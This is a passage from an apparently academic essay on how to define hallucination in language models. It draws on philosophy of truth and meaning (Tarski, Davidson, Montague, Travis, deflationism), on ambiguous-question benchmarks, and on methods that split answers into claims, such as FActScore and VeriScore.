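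English has no obvious stronger language in which to define truth for it. Tarski's more basic worry is that nobody has specified exactly which expressions are English sentences or which of them one may assert. Without that specification, the question of whether English is inconsistent has no exact meaning, so he doesn't claim that it is. He holds that truth can be rigorously defined only for languages with an exactly specified structure. For other languages, he allows an approximate solution, which is to replace the language, or the part of interest, with an exact one that differs from it as little as possible.

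### Extending the method to English

In 1933, Tarski had been more pessimistic about everyday language. In a passage that Davidson (1967) quotes in *Truth and Meaning*, Tarski warned that anyone who wants to apply exact methods to it must first take on the "thankless task of a reform of this language". This would mean defining its structure, removing its ambiguities and splitting it into a series of languages, each the metalanguage of the one before. He doubted that the result would still be natural.

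The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that this was too pessimistic. People learn a limited number of words and can then understand an unlimited number of sentences, so a theory of meaning has to explain how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words. Davidson argued that a truth definition like Tarski's, written for a natural language, would explain this. Such a theory would be empirical, and one could test it by checking whether it assigns the right truth conditions to selected sentences.

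He admitted that he had no answer to the liar paradox. He proposed to carry on anyway, since most problems of philosophical interest arise in a part of the language that contains very little set theory. He also denied that the method requires reforming English. Logicians since Gottlob Frege have known how to treat many uses of "all", "some" and "none", which gives a formal theory for one part of English. One can extend the theory to any other sentence by matching it with a sentence in that part that has the same truth conditions. For example, if the theory gives truth conditions for active sentences, adding a rule for turning them into passive ones extends it to passive sentences.

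A truth definition may not fully explain what sentences mean. Davidson observes that it is correct to say that "snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, since both sides are true. He argues that even this statement would be acceptable in a theory that got every other sentence right based on that sentence's structure, though he finds it hard to see how such a theory could include it. This limitation matters less for defining hallucination, because a verdict depends only on whether a sentence is true, but the definition must still give the right result for every sentence.

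Davidson ended with a "staggering list of difficulties and conundrums". Nobody had a satisfactory account of sentences about what would have happened, about probability or causes, or about belief and intention. Adverbs, words like "water" and "snow", and adjectives in phrases such as "a good actress" were also problems. Being a good actress is different from being good and being an actress. But if the theory treats "is a good actress" as a single predicate, it needs separate predicates for "is a good mother", "is a good companion to dogs", and so on without end.

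The logician Richard Montague was more confident, and saw "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics*, 2011). In the early 1970s, he wrote complete sets of rules for fragments of English, pairing every rule of grammar with a rule of meaning. If "walk" stands for the set of those who walk and "sing" for the set of those who sing, then "walk and sing" stands for the set of everyone in both sets, so if John walks and sings, John walks.

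Montague's rules also cover sentences whose meaning can't be given using only sets of actual things. "John finds a unicorn" implies that there is a unicorn, but "John seeks a unicorn" can be read in a way that does not. Montague accounted for the difference with possible worlds, which represent ways things might have been. "Every man loves a woman" can mean that all men love the same woman or that each loves some woman or other, and his rules derive the sentence in two ways, one for each meaning. Later work in the same tradition added accounts of questions and of pronouns that refer to something mentioned in an earlier sentence.

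Sentences about belief are still difficult for the theory. "Groundhog" and "woodchuck" name the same species, so the theory makes "John believes that Phil is a groundhog" equivalent to "John believes that Phil is a woodchuck", although John may accept that Phil is a groundhog and reject that he is a woodchuck. Semanticists have proposed several repairs, including impossible worlds where groundhogs are not woodchucks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing fully explicit fragments has become much less popular since the 1980s, and most semanticists now study particular phenomena instead. They have rules for many constructions but no single set for the whole language.

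Even with a complete set, a definer would still have to supply two things. The first is the facts, because Montague's theory evaluates sentences in many models and does not specify which one matches the real world. The theory determines whether one sentence follows from another, which is the question van Deemter recommends asking about hallucination, but it cannot determine whether a sentence is true unless the definer also specifies the facts.

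Second, these theories explain how words combine but explain little about the words themselves. Davidson explicitly acknowledges that his theory would include the clause that "Bardot is good" is true if and only if Bardot is good, which transfers any mystery about "good" to the metalanguage. Similarly, for van Deemter's example, a Davidsonian theory would include the clause that "It's a warm day" is true if and only if it is a warm day. This clause is correct, but two evaluators who disagree about whether 22 °C is warm can both accept it.

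### Words that depend on the speaker and the time

"I am tired" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, or true in the evening and false in the morning. Words such as "I", "now", "here" and "this", which refer to different things on different occasions, are called indexicals. Davidson deals with them by making truth a relation between a sentence, a person and a time:

"I am tired" is true as spoken by person $p$ at time $t$ if and only if $p$ is tired at $t$.

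The philosopher David Kaplan developed a fuller theory, in which an expression has what he called a "character", a rule that takes the context of use and returns what the expression contributes on that occasion. The character of "I" is the same for everyone and returns whoever is speaking. Montague had also suggested adding details of the context as parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fixed, finite list of such parameters as fairly standard in formal semantics.

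A definition of hallucination needs the same addition. The function $V(x, y)$ takes only an input and an output, so for a given input, its value for "Today is Tuesday" is the same on Tuesday and Wednesday. It has to become $V(x, y, c)$, where $c$ is the context. The definer must then decide what the context is. If a chatbot writes the sentence just before midnight and the user reads it just after, the value depends on which time the definition uses. Most sentences raise this issue because the present tense is an indexical element, as Davidson points out. Even "Paris is a capital", in the tiny language above, should have a date. These choices make the definition longer, but a definer can make them once and write them down.

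### Sentences that depend on the purpose

The philosopher Charles Travis found sentences whose truth seems to vary even when the speaker, the facts and the meaning of every word stay the same. In one version of his best-known example, Pia paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. When a photographer needs green leaves for a picture, Pia says, "The leaves are green," which seems true. A botanist then asks for green leaves for an experiment. Pia repeats the sentence about the same painted leaves, and now it seems false.

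Saying that the sentence is true if the painted leaves are green doesn't help, because "green" raises the same question in the truth condition as in the original sentence. The problem also arises in sentences that have nothing to do with paint. A chatbot's statement that Paris is a little over two hours from London is right if the user plans to take the train and wrong if the user plans to drive. According to Hansen, the leaves example has "spawned" its own literature on colour adjectives, while Travis thinks such dependence on the occasion is a pervasive feature of how we understand language.

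Contextualists accept both verdicts on Pia. Some treat "green" as a hidden indexical that means green in whatever respect matters on the occasion. The photographer cares about the surface, and the botanist cares about the natural colour. Others place the variation in the noun. They argue that our concept of a leaf covers both its surface and its tissue and does not settle which one an adjective describes. Either way, anyone defining when the sentence is true needs a rule for finding the relevant respect. That respect depends on a person's purpose, which no device can determine the way a clock determines the time "now" refers to.

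Semantic minimalists reply that the sentence has the same truth condition on both occasions, and that only what Pia conveys by it changes. This gives anyone defining hallucination a stable function, but most people will think its verdict is wrong in one of the two cases. If painted leaves are green, Pia told the botanist the truth, however misleading it was, and a chatbot that gave the same answer would not have hallucinated. If painted leaves are not green, she told the photographer something false.

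Philosophers care which of these accounts is right because they want to know where the boundary between meaning and use lies. The choice matters less for defining hallucination, because each account requires us either to judge the purpose or to accept some unnatural verdicts. The input $x$ often helps, since the function can use a mention of leaf chemistry in the botanist's message. But a formal definition would still need a rule for working out the relevant respect from any message a user might send.

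W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation raises a more radical doubt. Quine argued that a linguist translating an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone could write several manuals that all fit the behaviour but conflict with one another, and that no further fact would make one of them right. Davidson argues that we need to know what people believe to tell what they mean, and vice versa. Someone who calls a whale a fish may be wrong about whales, or may use "fish" for anything with fins that lives in the sea. Davidson advises charity, which means choosing an interpretation that makes speakers consistent and mostly right, but he concedes that this does not single out one theory. Someone writing a definition can choose one interpretation of English and stick to it. But charity is an awkward policy for detecting hallucinations, because an evaluator who always reinterpreted a model's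 words to make them true would never find any.

### Judging claims without a theory

Someone could object that checking a chatbot doesn't require a theory of truth conditions in practice, since people mark exams and check newspaper articles without one.

The best support for this objection comes from deflationism, the view that truth has no hidden nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists hold that calling "snow is white" true is in some strong sense equivalent to saying that snow is white, and that this is all there is to say about its truth. Horwich's *Truth* (1998) defends a version called minimalism, which is different from the semantic minimalism above. On this view, someone who wants to know whether "Lyon is a capital" is true only has to find out whether Lyon is a capital.

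Ordinary speakers seem to agree. Tarski mentions a survey in which only 15 per cent of people accepted that "true" means "agreeing with reality", but 90 per cent accepted that "it is snowing" is true exactly when it is snowing, which is an instance of schema (T).

Deflationists can also explain why a definition of hallucination needs the word "true". The requirement that every claim in an output be true is a general one, and it covers claims we have not seen. Without the word, the definition would need a separate condition for each possible claim: if the output contains the claim that Lyon is a capital, then Lyon is a capital; if it contains the claim that snow is white, then snow is white; and so on without end. Tarski gives a similar reason for keeping the word. We can say that the first sentence Plato wrote is true without knowing which sentence it was, but we cannot then assert the sentence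 itself instead.

Under deflationism, graders don't have to settle the nature of truth before they start. A competent speaker who knows the relevant facts can judge most claims, and can often tell from the conversation which sense of "green" matters. But deflationism doesn't explain how to write a rule that a machine could apply without that competence.

One has to understand a sentence to get from "this sentence is true" to "snow is white". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to deflationism based on this point, that the sentence "snow is white" is true only if snow is white and the words mean that snow is white. Some deflationists reply that their theory concerns propositions, the things that sentences express, and others that it concerns sentences that already have a meaning. Both replies are reasonable defences of deflationism, but both assume that the definer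 has already made the first decision. Quine, who was also a deflationist, applied his view of truth to "eternal" sentences, which, unlike Pia's remark about the leaves, have all their contextual details filled in.

Michael Dummett argued that schema (T) cannot explain both truth and meaning at once. If we know what a sentence means, we can use the schema to explain what it is for the sentence to be true. If we already understand truth, we can use the schema, as Davidson does, to give the sentence's meaning. Horwich compares trying to do both to solving a single equation with two unknowns. Philosophers still disagree about whether this makes deflationism incompatible with Davidson's approach to meaning. Either way, anyone who uses the schema to define truth has to get the meanings of sentences from somewhere else.

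Suppose a program must grade "It's a warm day" using only the clause that the sentence is true if and only if it is a warm day. The program cannot apply the clause unless it can already tell which days are warm. A language model will return a verdict, but the verdict will depend on how that model treats the word "warm", and a formal definition was meant to remove this kind of judgement. We could instead stipulate that "warm" means "above 20 °C". The sentence then follows from van Deemter's data, which put the temperature above 22 °C, and a very simple program can confirm it. With a threshold of 25 °C, it would not follow. Both thresholds are exact, and there is no basis in ordinary English for choosing between them. As Tarski remarked about the word "true", giving an everyday word a fixed meaning always involves some departure from how people use it.

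## Questions with more than one right answer

A sentence can have exact truth conditions and be true without being the right answer to a question. "Lyon is in France" is true, but it doesn't answer "What is the capital of Georgia?" A definition of correctness must therefore also specify which responses are right for each question. The simplest rule allows one response per question, as Xu and colleagues' function $f$ does. Kalai and colleagues make almost the same assumption in their result on birthdays, where the only valid responses are the right date, written in one fixed format, and "I don't know". Many ordinary questions don't fit this pattern, for four reasons.

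### Why one answer per question is too few

Some questions have several readings. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be about the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, or the US state, whose capital is Atlanta. The readings can be harder to notice, as in "When did the Simpsons first air on television?", an example from *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The Simpsons first appeared in an animated short on 19 April 1987 and in their own prime-time show on 17 December 1989.

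Other questions have one meaning, but their answer depends on an unstated time or place. The answer to "When will the next Olympics be held?" changes after each Games. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) quotes a request to a voice assistant that leaves out the country: "Ok Google, what's the capital?"

A single fact can also have true answers at several levels of detail. If someone's birthday is 30 September, "in autumn" is also true. The Colosseum is in Rome, in Italy and in Europe, and each of these answers implies the next. "On Earth" is true too, so a definition of correctness needs a minimum level of detail. Sometimes the question sets that minimum, as when Kalai and colleagues asked for a birthday as a day and a month. Otherwise, whoever writes the definition has to choose it. If the grader accepts only a date, a model that has learned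 only the season has to guess among about 90 dates or score nothing, even though it could truthfully answer "in autumn".

Finally, some tasks are open-ended. One good answer to "How should I organize my desk?" is to use a drawer organiser, and another is to tidy the cables. Nobody could list every good answer, so Lee and colleagues store one representative answer to each question of this kind.

None of these cases requires people to disagree about the facts. Disputes between people who agree on what a question means are a separate problem.

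### Sets, contexts and relations

The smallest change to the definition is to replace the single output $f(x)$ with a set of correct answers $A(x)$. For the question about Georgia, the set is

$$A(x) = \{\text{Tbilisi}, \text{Atlanta}\}$$

and an output is correct if it belongs to the set. Somebody has to list every reading in advance, along with every acceptable answer to each reading at every permitted level of detail. This is feasible for capitals but hopeless for advice about desks.

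Another option is to keep one correct answer but make it depend on the context $c$ as well as the question $x$. Then $f(x, c)$ is "Tbilisi" if the context concerns the country of Georgia and "Atlanta" if it concerns the US state. This requires listing the features of the context that matter and giving the right answer for every combination of their values. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) identifies fourteen things that a question about finance can leave unspecified. If each had only two possible values, there would be $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations, although a given question may leave only a few of the fourteen unspecified.

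The most flexible option is a relation $R$ between questions and whole responses, where $R(x, y)$ holds if $y$ is an acceptable response to $x$. This is mathematically equivalent to giving each question a set of acceptable responses, but in practice the definer has to decide about lists, clarifying questions and refusals as well as plain answers. Using a relation also encourages the definer to state a rule instead of listing cases. In Xu and colleagues' string-listing task, for example, one short condition covers infinitely many correct lists. For the desk, the definer would need a rule for what makes advice good, and nobody has one.

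### One question and four responses

Yadav and colleagues ask, "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" This is an Indian investment fund that investors can hold through two plans. Both plans contain the same investments, but the Regular plan's fees include a commission for whoever sold it, so it returns less than the Direct plan. Using public price records up to 30 September 2026, Yadav and colleagues calculate correct figures for five defensible readings. Three of them are enough here:

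- Regular plan, over three years: 13.97 per cent a year
- Direct plan, over three years: 14.72 per cent a year
- Direct plan, over five years: 15.67 per cent a year

Suppose that the person asking holds the Regular plan and wants the three-year figure, but mentions neither. One chatbot responds "14.72 per cent a year". Another gives all three figures and labels each with its plan and period. A third asks which plan the user holds and which period they mean, and a fourth says "I don't know". The rules grade these responses as follows:

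| Rule | "14.72 per cent a year" | All three, labelled | Clarifying question | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output: 13.97 per cent | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Set of the three figures | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Same set, scored by coverage | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Function of question and context | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
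| Relation based on Yadav and colleagues' policy | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The plain set accepts only the response that would mislead this user. The labelled list fails because the list as a whole isn't one of the three figures. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring how well a response covers the set. Precision $P$ is the share of the response's answers that are in the set, and recall $R_c$ is the share of the set that the response includes. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score:

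$$F_1 = \frac{2 P R_c}{P + R_c}$$

The response "14.72 per cent a year" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5. The labelled list scores 1 and is close to what the ASQA benchmark rewards. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov, 2023) describes ASQA as requiring a long answer that summarises the several answers to an ambiguous question.

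The function of question and context correctly rejects "14.72 per cent a year" for this user. But it also rejects the labelled list, in which the user could find the right figure, and the clarifying question, which is sensible when a chatbot doesn't know the context. The function specifies the right answer for someone who knows which plan and period the user means, but not how to reply without knowing.

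The relation can cover this situation, but only after whoever defines it has chosen a policy. Under Yadav and colleagues' policy, a chatbot should answer for the user's own case if it is known, and otherwise state the basis of its answer and name the alternatives that matter. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer, and decline if the data cannot provide an answer. The labelled list therefore passes, and the clarifying question fails because the chatbot could have given labelled figures. Other researchers would choose differently. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for the model to ask. Kalai and colleagues would accept "I don't know", and they complain that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that answer or for requesting clarification.

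An evaluation should not accept every clarifying question as correct, because a model could then pass by never answering. Yadav and colleagues tested a prompt that made a small model compare the question with the data before answering. On data with unclear labels, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but clarifying questions rose from 1 to 33 and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. When the labels were clear, the model still asked unnecessary questions in 21 of 53 cases. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) scores whether a model chooses correctly between asking and answering at each turn of a conversation, so its ground truth has to include the right choice for each turn.

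### How many questions are ambiguous

For *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions from an existing benchmark, and wrote a more specific version of the question for each answer. By this method, over half of the questions were ambiguous. Models had to produce the whole set of answers with their rewritten questions. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), 575 of the ambiguous questions split into 2,460 specific ones, or about 4.3 each.

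The figure of "over half" depends on how thoroughly the annotators searched. Huang and colleagues left these questions out of their main dataset partly because the annotators had applied inconsistent thresholds for ambiguity and because searching Wikipedia for every plausible answer turns up very fine distinctions.

Huang and colleagues instead used a language model to identify underspecified questions in four popular benchmarks, and found shares ranging from 15.9 per cent in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53.4 per cent in FRAMES. These figures are rough, since the model's labels matched existing ones only 71 per cent of the time on one test set and 77 per cent on another. It flagged, for example, "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The ground truth was Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The question doesn't specify the championship, the date or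 what "richest" means, so whoever supplied the ground truth had made assumptions about all three without recording them.

Huang and colleagues then had models rewrite the underspecified questions to add the missing details without changing the expected answers. GPT-4o's score on the HotpotQA benchmark rose from 34.6 to 51.8 per cent. The models that rewrote the questions had seen the expected answers, so some of the gain may come from hints, although the new questions shared few words with the answers. Huang and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. It still suggests that some apparent errors in these benchmarks are answers to a different reading of the question.

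### Variety without conflict

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers have confused ambiguity with variety. "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are different answers to the question about the Colosseum, but a user who receives one doesn't need to clarify anything. Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous only if two of its valid answers cannot both hold under a single interpretation. By this definition, the question about Georgia is ambiguous, but those about the Colosseum and the desk are not.

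They applied this definition to 1,679 questions from Min and colleagues' data. They removed the label "ambiguous" from 206 questions, about a third of those that had it, and added it to 15, which left 414 questions with the label. One of the 206 asked for the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, for which the annotators had listed a peak, a state and a country. The full dataset, QuireQA, also includes search queries, questions about people who share a name, and general requests, for a total of 4,703 items. Two authors independently labelled 150 of these items and agreed on 88 per cent.

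The ARCHIVE detector first uses a small classifier to pick out broken queries, such as "what is the". For the rest, a language model writes up to ten candidate answers as short sentences. Another model estimates, for every pair, whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The answers about Georgia produce many contradictions, those about the Colosseum mostly imply one another, and those about the desk mostly do neither. A final classifier takes the question and these estimates as input. It also learns to ignore a single invented answer, which would contradict all the others even if the question were clear.

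On factual questions without supporting documents, ARCHIVE's best F1 score for identifying ambiguous questions was 61.3, against 50.9 for the best rival using the same language model. For unambiguous questions, it scored 85.7 against 72.4. The paper reports a gain of up to 21.6 points on unambiguous questions, but that is over a weaker rival; the gain over the strongest is 13.2 points. When the models also received a relevant passage, ARCHIVE's lead on ambiguous questions shrank to 2.5 points. The test set had only 218 factual questions, and ARCHIVE, unlike most rivals, had trained on other questions labelled under the same definition. It also did better than its rivals on a separate set of altered quiz questions, so familiar data doesn't fully explain its advantage. Still, an F1 score of 61.3 is too low to rely on the detector alone to decide whether a question is ambiguous.

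The definition is an improvement because it separates differences in level of detail from differences in interpretation. However, it takes the valid answers and the interpretations as given. To decide whether two answers belonged to the same interpretation, the annotators had to judge whether one response could include both without making either "incorrect, irrelevant, or misleading". Lee and colleagues also excluded questions whose answers change over time, which removed 321 of the 2,000 they had sampled from Min and colleagues' data. They also excluded questions that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?"

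### What the user had in mind

Kalai and colleagues use the term "latent context" for information that would help to judge a response but appears in neither the prompt nor the response. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Similarly, two investors, one in the Direct plan and one in the Regular plan, might ask the same question about the fund and both receive the answer "14.72 per cent a year". The answer may be right for one and wrong for the other, but an evaluator cannot tell which from the exchanges alone. A definition can take the hidden context as a further input, just as it takes the time as an input when judging "Today is Tuesday", but the evaluator then has to know that context.

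Yadav and colleagues measured how much it matters for a grader to know which reading the user intended. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, a set of answers to grade, including 96 wrong ones, along with the underlying data and an explanation of each figure. When they also told it the intended reading, it passed none of the 96, but it rejected 23 of 61 acceptable answers. When they withheld the reading and asked only whether each response answered the question as asked, it passed 42 of the 96. All 42 were true on some other reading, without specifying that reading. In a sense, the grader made no mistake, because such a response does answer a vague question as asked.

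When a user means something the question doesn't state, an answer can be wrong or only unhelpful. One way to tell which is to check whether the response is true as an answer to the question the user meant. Suppose someone asks whether phones need charging, meaning corded landlines. If the chatbot says "Yes", its answer to the intended question is false. If it says "Mobile phones need charging", its answer is true whatever the user meant, and at worst unhelpful. "Italy" is also a true but unhelpful answer for someone who wants directions to the Colosseum.

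One could object that judging an answer by what the user meant blames the model for something it may have no way to know. If someone asks a passer-by for the capital of Georgia, meaning the state, and the passer-by thinks of the country and says "Tbilisi", it seems harsh to call the answer false. The objection is reasonable if the definition is meant to identify faults in the model. The definition could then count choosing a reading without saying so as an error only when the conversation, or other information available to the model, had made clear which reading was meant. If the aim is to measure how often users come away with false beliefs, the user's intention should decide.

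The objection is weaker when the hidden context is a fact about the user. "How much will I get if I sell?" is about the person asking, whether or not the model knows who that is. In one of Yadav and colleagues' cases, an investor living outside India would receive 536,350 rupees after tax, while the figure for a resident would be 552,835 rupees. When they removed the residence from the investor's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the resident's figure in all 20 runs and never mentioned the assumption. That figure is still wrong for this investor, even though the missing information explains the error. They had chosen this model because it failed in earlier trials, and two newer models looked up the residence when it was available and answered correctly every time.

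A definition that judges correctness from $x$ and $y$ alone can require every response to state its reading of the question whenever different readings lead to different answers. "14.72 per cent a year" then counts as incorrect for every user, including investors in the Direct plan, unless the response also gives the plan and period, which makes it correct for every user. The evaluator no longer needs to know what the user meant, but does need a list of readings and a threshold for when a difference matters. Yadav and colleagues ignore differences too small to show at the precision of the reported answer. The difference between the two plans is well above that threshold and comes to about 29,300 rupees over three years on an investment of one million rupees.

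## Dividing an answer into claims

An answer that gives only a birthday can be marked right or wrong as a whole, but a biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. With a single verdict on the whole text, a biography with one wrong date would get the same mark as one that is mostly invented. Evaluators therefore usually divide a long answer into claims and judge each separately. They have to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and the same answer can get different scores depending on how they divide it.

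### Cutting, checking and counting

The method became popular through a measure of accuracy for biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Sentences turned out to be too large a unit, because an average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40 per cent of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Annotators instead cut the biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Other annotators then looked for each fact in Wikipedia. The FActScore of an answer $y$ is the share of its claims that the source supports:

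$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported claims in } y}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

InstructGPT averaged 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 per cent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 per cent. The formula weights every claim equally, and the average covers only the prompts that a model answers, so refusing to answer does not lower a model's score.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), SAFE adds instructions to FActScore's prompt for splitting text, then uses a second prompt to make each claim understandable on its own.

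Most later systems follow a similar procedure. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Marie Curie's life is an inspiration. She was born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912." An evaluator would then:

1. Split the text into sentences and the sentences into claims, such as "She was born in Warsaw in 1867."
2. Restore what each claim needs from its context, here by replacing "She" with "Marie Curie".
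3. Drop whatever nobody can check, such as the first sentence.
4. Judge each remaining claim against a reference.
5. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

The order varies, and some systems merge steps. VeriScore, another system from 2024, handles the first three in a single prompt.

### One sentence, two scores

Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911, so the second sentence contains one false detail. Here are two ways to divide it:

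| Three claims | Six claims |
|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Curie was born in Warsaw. |
| | Curie was born in 1867. |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics. |
| | Curie's physics prize was for 1903. |
| **Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912.** | Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. |
| | **Curie's chemistry prize was for 1912.** |

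Only the claims in bold are false. The sentence scores 2/3 (67 per cent) on the left and 5/6 (83 per cent) on the right, although neither division adds or omits anything. Under a rule that fails any answer containing a false claim, the sentence fails with either division.

Real evaluations show the same effect. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used several methods to divide the biographies that twelve language models had written for Min and colleagues' study. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1 to 35.3 per cent. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical analysis, which often garbled the text and turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". The other methods gave averages between 33.0 and 35.3 per cent, but the choice among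 them could still reverse a close ranking. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT by 46.9 to 43.6 per cent with FActScore's prompt, but lost by 42.8 to 43.2 with a prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset.

For single sentences, the differences can be much larger. One of the biographies reported that John Nash showed an early aptitude for mathematics and earned his bachelor's and master's degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. WiCE's prompt divided this sentence into four claims, two of which included the year. FActScore's prompt produced nine claims, one of which included the year, and Wanner and colleagues' method produced nine, three of which did. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would score 50, 89 or 67 per cent respectively.

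Medical advice is harder to divide into claims than biographies are. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of extracting claims by scoring chatbot answers to 300 medical questions against one collection of medical texts. The average score was 45 per cent with FActScore's method, 63 per cent with its own and 65 per cent with VeriScore's. The last figure excludes 44 answers in which VeriScore found no claims.

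### No agreed smallest claim

Always dividing claims as finely as possible would remove the choice of how finely to divide them only if the division had a clear endpoint. The extraction prompt in *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text, describes atomic claims as "indivisible", which implies that there is one. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that there isn't. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim about each state, but "California implemented a plastic bag ban" also yields "California has implemented a ban", "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists".

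Wanner and colleagues look to philosophy for a rule about when to stop dividing. Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts consist of a single thing having a property or of a relation between things. On this basis, they manually divided one sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into 15 claims, including separate claims for the month, day and year of his death. But when they gave a language model examples divided on the same principle, it produced only 8 claims from that sentence and did not split the date, while WiCE's prompt produced 5 claims.

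Wanner and colleagues still prefer finer divisions, because these show more precisely where an error lies. They rate a method by how many claims it produces that the original sentence supports, which can reward claims that add little information. They exclude claims of existence, such as "California exists", but "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" would still count. Metropolitansky and Larson do not include fineness in their criteria, partly because earlier studies had not found that it consistently improves fact-checking.

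Recent prompts still differ in how finely they divide an answer. The prompt in *MaxIM* (2026) requires each claim to express a single fact. The one in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) requires facts to be "granular but not oversegmented", and puts several objects into one claim if the same statement applies to all of them. "Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" is therefore two claims under the first prompt and one under the second.

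Liu and colleagues point out that anyone evaluating free text has to choose how to divide it into claims. They leave that choice to the evaluation's designers and ask them to make the list of claims open to inspection. This approach is reasonable, but their definition of hallucination becomes formal only once somebody adds an exact extraction rule. A prompt to a language model is not an exact rule, because what counts as "a single fact" then depends on the model.

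### Conditions and hedges

Dividing a sentence is safe when "and" joins its parts, because "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. Dividing can go wrong with other constructions. "If A, then B" can be true when both A and B are false, and "She said that A" can be true when A is false.

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues found this problem in a medical answer. The original sentence advised that if some tests were rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist. A language model using FActScore's prompt extracted "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The answer asserted neither of the first two claims, and the third had lost its condition. An evaluator could then mark the answer down for a claim it never made. The opposite mistake is also possible because, as *DecMetrics* (2025) warns, the extracted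 claims can all be true and still misrepresent the original.

Hedges can disappear in the same way. Liu and colleagues require extraction to keep "X is true" apart from "X is likely true". Suppose a chatbot writes that a painting is probably by Vermeer, and it turns out to be by someone else. If the extracted claim is "The painting is by Vermeer", the chatbot has made an error. If the extracted claim keeps the hedge, it is about a probability, and the painter's identity alone doesn't show that the chatbot was wrong. Liu and colleagues' definition covers hedged claims only when they are definite enough to be false, as in "X is 70% likely to be true". This excludes most ordinary hedges, but that is better than treating them as plain assertions.

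One remedy is to check the extracted claims against the original text before checking whether they are true. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This removes invented claims, but it cannot recover anything the extraction left out.

### Too little context and too much

A claim can also lose information from the surrounding text. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete but omits the context of electric vehicles. A fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes healthcare regulations might mark it false, although this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

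One proposal is to judge missing context by its effect on the verdict. A language model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the evaluator searches for evidence on both versions. If the original claim has enough context, the two verdicts should agree. In tests of four extraction systems, they disagreed for about one claim in eight. Some of these disagreements may have arisen because the search engine returned different pages for the longer claim.

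Restoring all of a claim's context causes a different problem. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" needs both its date and its exclusion, because the figure may be wrong without them. But if the whole sentence is one claim, a wrong year makes the claim false even if the population figure is correct. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores the population as a core claim and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. The evaluator checks all three together but scores each separately, so a wrong year loses one point out of three.

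On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. The improvement is small. The human scores were based on FActScore's atomic facts, so the comparison partly measures how closely each system's way of dividing text matches that of FActScore's annotators.

Sometimes the context doesn't settle what a sentence means. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that both companies benefited in both fields, or that each benefited in one. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's system, uses a language model to decide whether readers would probably agree on one reading. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit, usually putting details inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace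 [in the Middle East]". Otherwise, it excludes the whole sentence. Excluding the sentence avoids guessing, but a false statement can go unchecked because another part of the same sentence is ambiguous.

### What to leave out

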